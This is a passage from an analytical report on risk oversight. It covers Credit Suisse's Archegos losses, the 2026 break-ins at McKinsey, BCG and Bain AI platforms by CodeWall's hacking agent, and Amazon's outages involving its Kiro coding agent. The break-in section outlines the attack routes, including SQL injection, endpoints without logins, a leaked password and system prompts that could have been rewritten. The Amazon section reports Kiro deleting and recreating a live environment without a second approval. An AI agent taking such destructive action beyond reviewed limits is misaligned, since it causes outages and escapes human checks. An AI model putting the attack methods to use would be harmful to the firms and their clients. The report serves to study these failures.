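In February 2021, analysts in both lines warned their managers that Archegos probably held the same shares at other banks. One of them added that if all the banks raised their margin requirements together, they could force Archegos to sell. Nobody passed this on to the committee in March. Later that month, Archegos used up its cash paying other banks and had nothing left for Credit Suisse.

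The analysts could recommend limits and raise concerns, but they could not make the business demand more margin. Even a direct instruction had little effect. In August 2020, the credit risk department insisted that the traders stop adding swaps that bet on rising prices at Archegos's existing margins. Two weeks later, the traders renewed six such swaps, worth $78 million, at a 7.5% margin. The lawyers found no evidence that the department had approved the renewals.

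The risk staff who saw the danger most clearly could not stop trades, but more senior risk officers had considerable formal authority to do so. Bank policy required the risk department's approval for any trade that took Archegos over its potential exposure limit, and the larger exceptions needed the signature of the investment bank's chief risk officer. That officer signed them and co-chaired the committee, but apparently never mentioned Archegos to the chief risk officer of the whole bank, who recalled first hearing of it on the evening of March 24, when Archegos said it could not pay.

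Each line also relied on the other. The traders did not check the limits before trading, because they left credit risk to the business's risk team. The credit risk department depended on the same team for details of Archegos's positions and any special tests. In September 2020, the committee heard that the business and the risk department had already agreed on what to do, and no one there challenged the plan. Three days later, the department cited the committee's discussion when it asked for a higher limit. At the top of the business, each of the two co-heads said that swaps with US clients were not his responsibility.

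A firmer response might not have prevented the loss, and Credit Suisse's lawyers declined to guess whether it would have. Archegos had told a Credit Suisse analyst that all its other banks used some form of dynamic or combined margining. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses, but Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, so better margin rules were probably not enough on their own.

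### Do strong risk departments reduce losses?

Credit Suisse is a single case, and it is well documented only because it failed. A broader test needs banks that did well too. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they recorded six facts about each bank:

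- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined these into one index of the risk function's strength and independence, using a statistical method that bases the weights on the data instead of the researchers' judgment.

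Their main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year, which came to 4.7% across the sample. When the index was one standard deviation higher, this figure was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model, which would reduce a 4.7% fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the 2007–2008 crisis had falls about 10.6% smaller during it, and higher scorers also had fewer bad loans. The effect is modest, and share prices are only an indirect guide to losses like the one on Archegos.

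Cautious banks may take fewer risks and also give their risk officers more standing. The 13.2% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in caution. To account for changes in caution, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs after the 1998 Russian financial crisis, and the association held. They concluded that changing caution could not explain all of the association, though they thought it explained part. The test depends on the assumption that those other banks' reforms affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk function.

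The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a more direct test. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took. The study compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, according to Drexel LeBow, a business school. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, likewise found that setting up a committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average.

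These results are compatible with the earlier study if a risk officer's standing matters more than whether the post exists. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, but in 2009 fewer than half had one among their five highest-paid executives. Credit Suisse had chief risk officers and plenty of committees. The results would also make sense if they mostly reflected how cautious the banks already were, in which case promoting the risk officer would achieve little. The index doesn't include whether the officer could halt a trade, so the evidence for giving risk officers that power comes mainly from individual cases.

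### How far this applies to AI

The case offers a limited lesson for AI, but it suggests that expertise protects an organization when the experts have high rank, independence from the business and the authority to stop it. One of Credit Suisse's later reforms required the bank to tell the chair of the board's risk committee whenever the business appealed a risk decision to a more senior risk manager. A company could apply the same rule when a product team tries to overturn a security team's refusal to approve an AI launch.

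The comparison with banks is weak in two ways. Banks set limits in dollars, so they can at least see a breach, while most companies have no agreed number for how much access an AI agent can safely have. Banks also have outside supervisors, who seem to limit how much risk they take. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, found that after a 2018 law relaxed oversight of some large US banks, those banks became riskier and more profitable. Most AI deployments have no comparable supervisor, so even a strong internal team would have less support than a bank's risk department.

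AI teams may have an easier task in one respect, though. Demanding $1 billion from Archegos could have lost the bank a client, but requiring a login on an internal chatbot does the business very little harm, so a security team should need less power to insist on it.

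## The AI platforms of McKinsey, BCG and Bain, 2026

Although a login is easy to require, in early 2026 McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had each left part of an important platform without one, and Bain had made a working password public. CodeWall, a London security startup, found all three lapses with an AI agent that searches for ways into computer systems. CodeWall's only employee was its founder, Paul Price, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. McKinsey had said in 2025 that advice on AI and related technology brought in 40% of its revenue.

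The evidence is much thinner than for the Shuttle or Archegos. No commission or law firm has published interviews with the people who built these platforms. Most of the public detail comes from the company that broke into them, which sells protection against such attacks.

### Three break-ins

McKinsey's staff use Lilli to search the firm's past research, analyze documents and prepare client work. On February 28, 2026, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. One of the 22 had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider's text run as a database command. Programmers have known about this kind of flaw since the 1990s, as The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out. Lilli's programmers had applied the standard defense to most of each request but missed a less obvious part.

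CodeWall says the agent could read and change the entire live database within two hours. Price told The Stack that the AI processing had cost $20. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that set how an AI model answers and what it refuses. Anyone who rewrote them could have changed the advice consultants got without changing the program itself. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo regards the exposed prompts as the part of the incident specific to AI, because the agent got in by ordinary means.

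Price's company emailed McKinsey on March 1. By the end of the next day, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints, blocked the public documentation and taken a development system offline.

CodeWall turned to the other two firms on March 12, three days after publishing its findings on Lilli. BCG's X Portal is a site for the firm's data and AI tools. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, the portal's public documentation covered 372 endpoints, most of them protected, but one ran database queries for anyone who sent them. BCG fixed that endpoint on March 14.

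Bain's Pyxis uses an outside supplier's data on billions of consumer purchases to help part of the firm's private equity practice assess companies, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. Pyxis had a login, but the agent took only 18 minutes to find a working username and password in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*. A second flaw then gave the agent access to the database. Bain learned of the problem on March 17, replaced the password the next day and had fixed everything by March 19.

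### What the intruder could reach

The firms and the startup disagree about how serious the break-ins were.

| Platform | What CodeWall said its agent could reach | The firm's side |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Lilli | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and the AI's instructions | An investigation found no evidence that anyone unauthorized accessed client data |
| BCG's X Portal | 3.17 trillion rows, including job histories and pay, plus the names of 399 BCG staff and the cases they worked on | The flaw affected an isolated store of anonymized, public data |
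| Bain's Pyxis | 159 billion rows of consumer purchases under pseudonyms, and 9,989 conversations with its chatbot | Pyxis runs separately from core client systems and holds no proprietary data |

The startup had a commercial reason to make the numbers sound large. Each of the three posts ends by inviting readers to book a call. In October 2026 the company formally launched with $4 million in funding, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the three hacks as demonstrations of CodeWall's product. In a Hacker News discussion of the company's post on Lilli, Price wrote that a language model had drafted most of the factual content from the agent's findings, so the post may contain mistakes that no person checked.

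Edward Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026) distinguishes between the data an intruder could reach, opened and copied. CodeWall's figures mostly describe what it could reach, while McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) concerns what was actually accessed, so both may be accurate. McKinsey's denial also covers only client data, whereas the first real record that CodeWall describes its agent seeing was an employee's identifier. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files themselves elsewhere and that they were "never at risk", which would mean the 728,000 figure counts file names.

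Kiledjian thinks the flaw was probably real but notes that the post on Lilli contained no screenshots or other proof of the flaw's scale. He also considers the nine days between discovery and publication too short for a full forensic review. The same doubt applies to McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" of access, which it gave to the press eight days after the first email. That finding is reassuring only if Lilli kept records that would have shown access, and McKinsey has not said what Lilli recorded.

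The other two disputes are harder to reconcile. BCG's and Bain's replies appear in Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, so the firms' exact wording may have been narrower. If the BCG data included employees' real names, as CodeWall reported, it was not all "anonymized". BCG saw several drafts of CodeWall's post and declined to comment for publication. Bain's reply also seems inconsistent with conversations in which, according to CodeWall, clients' staff asked about their competitors.

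None of the firms denies that it had a flaw to fix. McKinsey confirmed the one in Lilli, and Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had corrected the post before it appeared. That agreement matters more than the row counts for judging carelessness, which doesn't depend on the harm done.

### Security was part of Lilli's plan

Commentators quickly blamed haste. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) attributes the Lilli incident and an unrelated one at Sears to "rushed or misconfigured AI deployments". McKinsey's own history of Lilli confirms that the work was fast, but makes it hard to accept the stronger explanation that the AI team simply bypassed security.

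A small team built a proof of concept for Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform, in one week in March 2023, and a five-minute presentation won the leadership's support, according to the firm's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*. In April, a larger team spent two weeks planning and set up squads for different parts of the work, including one for safety and security. The first version took about five weeks to build. McKinsey then tested it with 200 users for three weeks and opened it to staff in stages, reaching everyone by October.

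The security squad therefore existed before the main build began. Security was also one of five criteria for technical decisions, along with cost, scalability, performance and timing. According to McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli's development*, legal and risk staff worked on the team that managed Lilli's data.

McKinsey hurried to launch Lilli partly for security reasons. ChatGPT was spreading rapidly in early 2023, and the firm wanted to give its consultants a safe alternative. A slower launch would have left them tempted for longer to paste client material into public tools. The security and product teams both had reasons to want Lilli soon, so the product team may not have had to overrule a request from security for delay.

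McKinsey wrote this history to present Lilli as a success. The firm does not say whether the squad had the power to block a release, or whether anyone tried to break into Lilli during those three weeks. The testing it describes measured the quality of Lilli's answers, which rose by 52% between the first and second weeks and by 32% between the second and third, about doubling overall if the second gain came on top of the first.

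The team could also halt the rollout, at least for some problems. Early on, a change in how Lilli split up documents caused it to invent answers, and McKinsey says it "quickly paused deployment" to correct this. Users can notice invented answers, but even months of feedback from thousands of consultants would be unlikely to reveal an endpoint without a login, because it works normally for them.

Rehme, Piontek and Marx give an explanation along these lines in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*. Prompted by the news about Lilli, they examined the AI assistant of another large organization, which they don't name. Its developers had left a test setting switched on in the live system, which exposed an administrator's password. The three argue that pressure for speed keeps everyone, including security staff, focused on the AI model rather than the ordinary software around it. They too picked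 their target and sell security services, and they cite no evidence from inside the organization to support this diagnosis. But misplaced attention fits McKinsey's account of its testing better than outright bypassing does.

### Why the gaps lasted

Speed is a reasonable explanation for a mistake in the summer of 2023, but by the time of the break-in every McKinsey employee had been able to use Lilli for 28 months, which was enough time to add the missing logins. The public record doesn't show when the 22 endpoints appeared. McKinsey kept adding features to Lilli after its launch, so some of the endpoints may have been new, in which case the pace of later additions matters more than the original five weeks. BCG and Bain have published no comparable timetable. The startup's suggestion that Bain's password had "probably" been exposed for months was a guess.

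The speed of the repairs is evidence against a deliberate gamble. McKinsey closed the open endpoints about a day after hearing of them, so leaving them open had saved it almost nothing, and an amoral calculator who knew about them would have closed them. Normalization of deviance is also a poor fit, because nothing public suggests that anyone at the three consultancies had noticed these gaps and accepted them. By contrast, Credit Suisse's staff measured their problem every week, and Thiokol's engineers had examined the burned O-rings.

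Weak ownership after launch would explain why nobody looked. The most specific evidence for it is also the least reliable. In the Hacker News discussion of CodeWall's post, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that:

- McKinsey required an outside penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, before launching a tool to even a small group
- Lilli had once been reachable only through the company's private network and staff login
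- much of the original team had probably left for client projects, because McKinsey penalizes people for doing internal work

One commenter guessed that a senior partner had Lilli put on the public internet. Another wrote that partners started internal tools to earn a good performance review and then moved on. Nobody has verified these comments or who wrote them.

If they are right, Lilli passed its security review as a private tool and somebody later made it public without repeating the review. Endpoints without a login are a modest weakness on a private network, but exposing them to the internet makes the weakness serious. McKinsey could easily check this account by finding out when each endpoint became public and who was responsible for it that day. The firm itself has provided only slight support for it. After an unrelated fault early in the rollout, McKinsey concluded that the team needed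 clearer accountabilities and more frequent sign-offs.

Clean security scans may have given McKinsey false assurance. CodeWall wrote that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in more than two years, and Price told The Stack that outside penetration tests had also missed the flaw. Price is an outsider who may not know everything McKinsey tested, and the flaw may not have been there for the full two years. But CodeWall tried a widely used free scanner that also missed it, and Kiledjian agrees that many tests would overlook this variant.

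Repeated clean scans can be much weaker evidence of security than they seem. Suppose a platform has a 20% chance of containing a serious hole, and a scanner finds 30% of such holes. One clean scan lowers the chance of a hole to about 15%. Two years of clean monthly scans would lower it to less than 1 in 20,000 if the scans were independent. But if the scanner cannot detect a particular flaw, repeating the scan does not help, so the chance may still be about 15% after two years. It is not known whether the scans reassured anyone at McKinsey.

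A scanner's blind spot explains only the injection flaw. The 22 open endpoints were in the documentation, where anyone could have compared them with the ones that required a login. Some endpoints are open on purpose (a login page has to be), so someone who understood the system would have had to review the list, and that again requires an owner. The excuse is even weaker at Bain, because CodeWall says any scanner could have flagged the password. Either nobody ran such a check on Pyxis or nobody acted on the result.

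These security lapses were careless because the firms knew to restrict access and did so almost everywhere. The agent found hundreds of Bain web addresses, most of them properly secured, and described Pyxis as different. Most of BCG's systems led to login pages. Even within Lilli, about nine in ten endpoints required authentication.

The contrast suggests that Pyxis was outside the routine that kept Bain's other systems secure. Bain said in its defense that Pyxis operates independently of its core client systems. Such separation limits the damage an intruder can do, but it can also mean that the people who secure the core systems never check the separate one. Bain has not said who was responsible for securing Pyxis.

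### Giving advice and following it

All three firms sell advice on using AI, and at least two had strict rules or firm views about security. According to McKinsey's *Information security overview*, staff must escort office visitors and lock away printed client papers they are not using. But McKinsey's AI platform, Lilli, stored consultants' conversations about client work as readable text in a database that an outsider could reach, according to CodeWall.

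Bain had warned other companies about overconfidence. Bain & Company's *Bolstering cybersecurity capabilities during Covid-19 and beyond* reports Bain's research from late 2019, which found that executives at many companies overestimated their cybersecurity and that only one company in four followed the most important practices. Bain's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026) requires an approved security plan before a supplier's outside connection to Bain's systems goes live, and lets Bain test suppliers' equipment for vulnerabilities. Bain updated the code in May 2026, two months after the break-in, so it may partly reflect what Bain learned from Pyxis.

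The gap between the firms' advice and their own practice is better explained by how they assign work than by hypocrisy. Telling a client that every system needs an owner and a security review takes general knowledge, but securing Lilli required a particular person to check more than 200 endpoints and repeat the job whenever the team added one. A firm can have hundreds of people who are good at giving this advice and nobody assigned to check its own systems. None of the three firms has said whether its own risk advisers ever examined these platforms.

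The firms' response to the break-ins suggests that they had the necessary skills. McKinsey made its repairs in about a day, and BCG and Bain took about two. McKinsey also brought in an outside forensics firm, and Bain hired outside security specialists. The firms lacked a process that would have had skilled people look for the flaws before an outsider pointed them out.

### Chosen targets and no comparison group

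Price told The Stack that he chose these firms by asking an AI model for high-profile organizations with published disclosure policies, which are rules for outsiders who look for security flaws and report them. This method probably favors firms that take security seriously, since a careless firm is less likely to have such a policy. Price regards McKinsey's policy as explicit authorization for this test, but that is disputed. The program covers designated systems, according to DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026), and Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli was one of them.

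CodeWall, the startup, picked BCG and Bain because they resembled McKinsey. It describes Bain as a test of the theory that if two of the three leading consultancies had critical flaws, the third probably did too. But by CodeWall's own dates, the agent began work on both BCG and Bain on March 12, so CodeWall could have had the BCG result for at most a few hours before starting on Bain.

The three platforms that CodeWall's agent hacked were not a random sample of corporate AI platforms, and CodeWall's list of published research contains successful hacks but no count of failed attempts. The three successes would be much weaker evidence that serious flaws are common if the agent had also tried thirty other companies and found nothing. In a random sample, finding serious flaws in all three platforms would rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate of such flaws below about 37%, because 0.37 × 0.37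 × 0.37 is about 0.05.

The search within each firm creates a similar problem. Suppose a company has 300 systems reachable from the internet, and each has a 1% chance of a serious security hole, whether or not it uses AI. The chance that at least one has a hole is about 95%. An agent that can examine all 300 will almost always find something, so a single bad system at Bain is not surprising. It would mean more if the bad system were repeatedly an AI platform, as seems to be the case here, but Price chose these firms for their prominent AI projects, and two of the three systems are only loosely AI platforms. The exposed part of BCG's portal was mainly a warehouse of employment data, and Pyxis is largely a database of purchases with a chatbot attached. Only Lilli was built around a language model from the start.

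These incidents therefore show that all three firms left out a precaution they used elsewhere, but not that this is more common in AI projects than in other new software. A fair test would run the same agent for the same amount of time on AI platforms and on other software of similar age, at companies chosen at random, and publish the failures along with the successes. The startup may already have some of the data, since its agent mapped all of BCG's and Bain's public systems before choosing one at each firm.

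## Amazon's AI coding tools and its outages, 2025 and 2026

More inside information is available about Amazon's outages than about the consultancies' break-ins, because several Amazon employees described the outages to reporters and the company responded publicly. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing that other businesses rely on to operate, and also sells them AI coding tools. In December 2025, one AWS service in one region failed for about 13 hours after engineers let an AI agent make changes to it. Larger outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, and the company and the Financial Times disagreed about how much AI was involved.

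### The December interruption

The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, and the region was one of two in mainland China. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool Amazon had launched that July. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service ran on.

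According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, which AWS would normally have required. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

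Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the problem was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said no customer had asked about the interruption. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

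The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and both sides agree that the engineer had too much access. They disagree about whether the tool or the access caused the outage. Amazon called the event "brief" but didn't say how long it lasted.

### A rule for people that did not reach the agent

Under a two-person rule, one engineer proposes a change and another approves it before it reaches production, the live systems that customers use. The rule protects against honest mistakes because the second engineer may notice what the first overlooked.

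When someone tries to delete an environment, the software checks whether that person's role allows it and, if so, proceeds. Approval by a second person may be a separate step or just a team habit. An agent using an engineer's role will pass the permission check, but it will need a second approval only if someone has built that requirement into the path the agent takes. Similarly, a shop might require two signatures on large checks but give an assistant the password to its online bank account, which lets the assistant send money alone.

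If the Financial Times' sources are right, this is how Kiro got an engineer's power without the check on it. Amazon pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless the user changes that setting. But the request goes to the engineer using Kiro, so still only one person checks the action. The engineer either approved the deletion or had already told Kiro not to ask, and the phrase "without intervention" suggests the second.

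After the incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This suggests that a second approval was usual before December but the software did not always require it.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week in early March, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On March 5, they could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 120,000 lost orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5.

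Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, reviewed the problems at a weekly operations meeting on March 10. In a briefing note, staff had described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to Futurism, they also blamed the incidents partly on "novel GenAI usage" for which Amazon had not finished developing safeguards and good practice. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC also reported the deletion, according to Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026).

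In a published correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. The table compares Amazon's replies with the reports.

| What news outlets reported | Amazon's reply | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code | Yes. Amazon was counting outages from a single week, and AI can assist a change without writing the code |
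| Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | They do not need it | Possibly, if Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it |
| Amazon held a mandatory meeting about the outages | It was a regular weekly meeting | Yes. A regular meeting can be mandatory and can focus on one problem |

In the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have read the same page and made the same mistake, which is presumably why Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI". But an AI tool can repeat old advice without showing its age, which someone reading the page might notice. Amazon didn't say in its correction which outage this was, so it would be wrong to blame AI for the millions of lost orders.

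The deletion from the briefing note resembles what happened at NASA in 1985, when a one-page summary left out the effect of cold on the O-rings. But the change may have been innocent, made by somebody who thought the draft exaggerated AI's role. Amazon says that attendees did discuss the incident involving an AI tool at the meeting and that it has updated its internal guidance. If so, at least part of the warning reached the people who could act on it.

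Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it, according to NDTV. Their changes also had to pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called these measures "controlled friction". They reportedly applied to critical changes in general, which would explain how Amazon could tighten approvals while denying it had a new approval rule for AI.

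### Blaming the user or the tool

Amazon's best argument is that any tool could have caused the December fault. If a role has too many permissions, a script or a tired engineer can use it to delete the same environment. A company that blamed Kiro might restrict Kiro and leave the faulty role in place. AWS had a much larger outage on December 7, 2021, when an automated program meant to make its network more reliable set off a surge of traffic. Fortune (2021) reported that the outage disrupted Netflix, Disney's theme parks and sales of Adele tickets. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

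The argument is useful for deciding what AWS should repair, but it is a weak defense of how AWS deployed Kiro. AWS normally wanted a second person to approve changes because engineers make mistakes when they work by hand. If it let an agent make the same changes without that approval, the deployment was careless, however reliable the agent was.

An agent can also do more damage than engineers even if it makes mistakes at the same rate. Suppose engineers make one destructive mistake in every 1,000 changes and reviewers catch four out of five, so one change in 5,000 causes damage. An equally accurate agent working without review causes damage in one change in 1,000, five times as often. If the agent also triples the number of changes, there will be fifteen times as many damaging ones.

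Agents can also fail in ways that ordinary scripts do not. *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes AWS research on agents that reason for a long time without checking the system they are working on. Their assumptions drift from the system's real state, and they then issue commands based on them. It isn't known whether Kiro did this in December. Anoop Deoras, a director of applied science at AWS, warned that without guardrails "we may be flying blind" and recommended testing agents in a sandbox first. He compared this to how software engineers have always tested new features before release, so AWS had people who understood the precaution.

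The dispute depends largely on whether the system would have required a second approval if an engineer had used the same role to delete the environment by hand. If so, the gap was specific to the agent, and Amazon's argument fails. If not, the fault was in AWS's access controls generally, and Kiro happened to be the first to expose it. The Financial Times account suggests that a second approval would have been required, but Amazon's description of the role is consistent with either answer.

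Accident researchers such as Turner, who doubted that one person's error is often enough to cause a disaster, would accept that a user made an error and still regard the explanation as unfinished. People make errors all the time, so an investigator wants to know why this one took down a service for 13 hours. That means finding out:

- who gave the role such broad permissions, and why nobody noticed
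- why one person could delete a live environment
- why restoring the service took so long

Each answer could lead to a fix. Blaming only "user error" leads mainly to telling engineers to be more careful. Blaming "AI" can end an inquiry just as early, because it draws attention away from the permissions.

Amazon's engineers seem to work the way these researchers recommend. The company says its Correction of Error process examines incidents whether or not they affected customers, and after December it trained staff and also changed its access rules. Turner would probably have agreed with the company's admission, in its March correction, that weaknesses in its own systems had let a mistake by engineers do more damage than necessary.

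Amazon also has a commercial reason to deny that AI caused outages, because it sells Kiro to the same customers who rely on AWS. GeekWire notes that this makes stories about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. Amazon's denials are therefore poor evidence of what its internal review found. The Financial Times' sources are also imperfect evidence, since they were anonymous and may have had their own complaints about the tools.

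### Targets for using AI

Amazon was pressing its engineers to use AI when the outages happened. In an internal memo in November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer failure, it encouraged them to use its own tool, Kiro, instead of competitors' tools. The company would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon also told engineers in the memo that their feedback would help improve its products, so they were testing the tools while also running services.

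Unnamed sources said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* describes this as a goal for AI in general, not a quota for Kiro, although the November memo made Kiro the obvious way to meet it. An internal document told teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets", People Matters reports. The same document mentioned Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target, so whoever wrote it recommended the targets despite knowing their usual danger.

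Amazon says it tracks AI use to help employees. The company said it shares information on adoption and good practice "during review cycles and throughout the year", in a statement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*. It also told staff that how many tokens (the units of text an AI model processes) they used would not count in performance reviews. Several employees thought managers were watching anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure", according to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026).

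Some employees responded by running AI agents on pointless tasks to climb KiroRank, a leaderboard that colleagues had built to rank AI use. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29, 2026, and told Fortune that it had been a test version that only some employees used. Treadwell said its creators had "good intentions" but that it had raised costs, according to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

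The evidence that this pressure contributed to the outages is weaker. An engineer could meet a weekly target by asking Kiro to explain a piece of code, without giving it access to a live system. People Matters reports that a software engineer in Amazon's retail division told the Guardian that pressure to use AI had led to "worse quality code". Another Amazon engineer told Fortune that people were giving up code review altogether. These are individual impressions, and Amazon says no AI-written code was involved in the March outages.

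The pressure more plausibly affected the order in which Amazon introduced AI tools and safeguards. Amazon was setting goals for AI use when, according to its own briefing note, it had not fully established the safeguards. The note concerned the retail site, so it is only indirect evidence about AWS. But a company that sets a deadline or target for adopting AI and none for safeguards should expect adoption to come first.

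Job cuts may also have made reviews harder. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and in March it asked for more human review of its most important systems. There is no direct evidence that a shortage of reviewers caused any of the outages.

### How well Amazon learned

Amazon's reset came within days of the worst retail outage. How quickly AWS acted after December is less clear. It announced its peer review rule in February 2026, when responding to the Financial Times, but may have introduced it earlier.

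Peer review is a sensible remedy because it protects against mistakes by both people and agents, provided it applies to both. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered an agent's access to production. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and an agent then uses it, nobody has reviewed what the agent does, which would leave much the same gap as in December.

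The lesson may also have spread slowly within the company. Three months after the Cost Explorer failure in December, retail staff wrote that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were incomplete. The March outages had different faults, and AWS's new rule might not have prevented any of them. But if Amazon reviews its errors as systematically as it says, it could have used the December failure to check agents' permissions and approvals across the company.

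Amazon's attitude to measuring AI use changed in October 2026, when senior engineers revised the official description of a software engineer's job to emphasize results over tools. The accompanying memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, admits that some teams had measured token use or adoption and calls such metrics "deeply flawed". It warns that treating them as targets could increase costs and complexity. But it claims that the metrics correlate well with useful output, and it urges engineers who have not adopted AI to do so "as soon as possible".

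The stricter reviews may not have lasted beyond June, when the 90-day reset that began in early March ended. Amazon intended to strengthen its longer-term safeguards during the reset, but it is unclear whether the two-review requirement survived. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week, though work that fast can still include proper review. Amazon could show whether its reforms lasted by publishing how many serious incidents it had before and after the reset, and how often a second person reviewed an agent's changes to live systems.

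## What surveys and interviews show about other organizations

Investigators and reporters examined NASA, Credit Suisse, the consultancies and Amazon because something had gone wrong there, so those cases can't show how common careless deployment is. Surveys cover thousands of organizations, including many with no known incident, and suggest that missing precautions are common. But they rarely establish whether an organization that skips a precaution for AI uses it elsewhere, so they usually can't distinguish careless deployment from generally weak security.

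### Pressure to approve AI

The largest survey comes from TrendAI, the part of the security company Trend Micro that sells to businesses. It hired the polling firm Sapio Research to question 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries. According to TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. About one in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said competition and internal demand had overridden them. 57% said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it, and only 38% of organizations had comprehensive AI policies.

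These answers suggest that production pressure extends well beyond companies with adoption targets like Amazon's. They don't show how often managers gave in to it, because the 67% includes any who refused and any who approved the project after fixing the problem. "Security concerns" could also mean anything from a missing login to a general unease about chatbots, and some pressure is normal wherever one group proposes projects and another checks them. The one in seven who described extreme concerns are better evidence of carelessness, though even they were judging their own warnings.

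The pressure is older than the current wave of AI. A year before ChatGPT appeared, Trend Micro's *90% of IT Decision Makers Believe Organizations Compromise on Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that 82% of IT decision-makers had felt pressured to play down cyber risks to their board. The 90% in the title said their business would compromise on security for goals such as productivity. AI may just be the latest project to compete with security. Trend Micro sells security products, so its questions may also have tended to produce this kind of answer. The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether the pressure has grown.

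### Who is in charge, and who can switch it off

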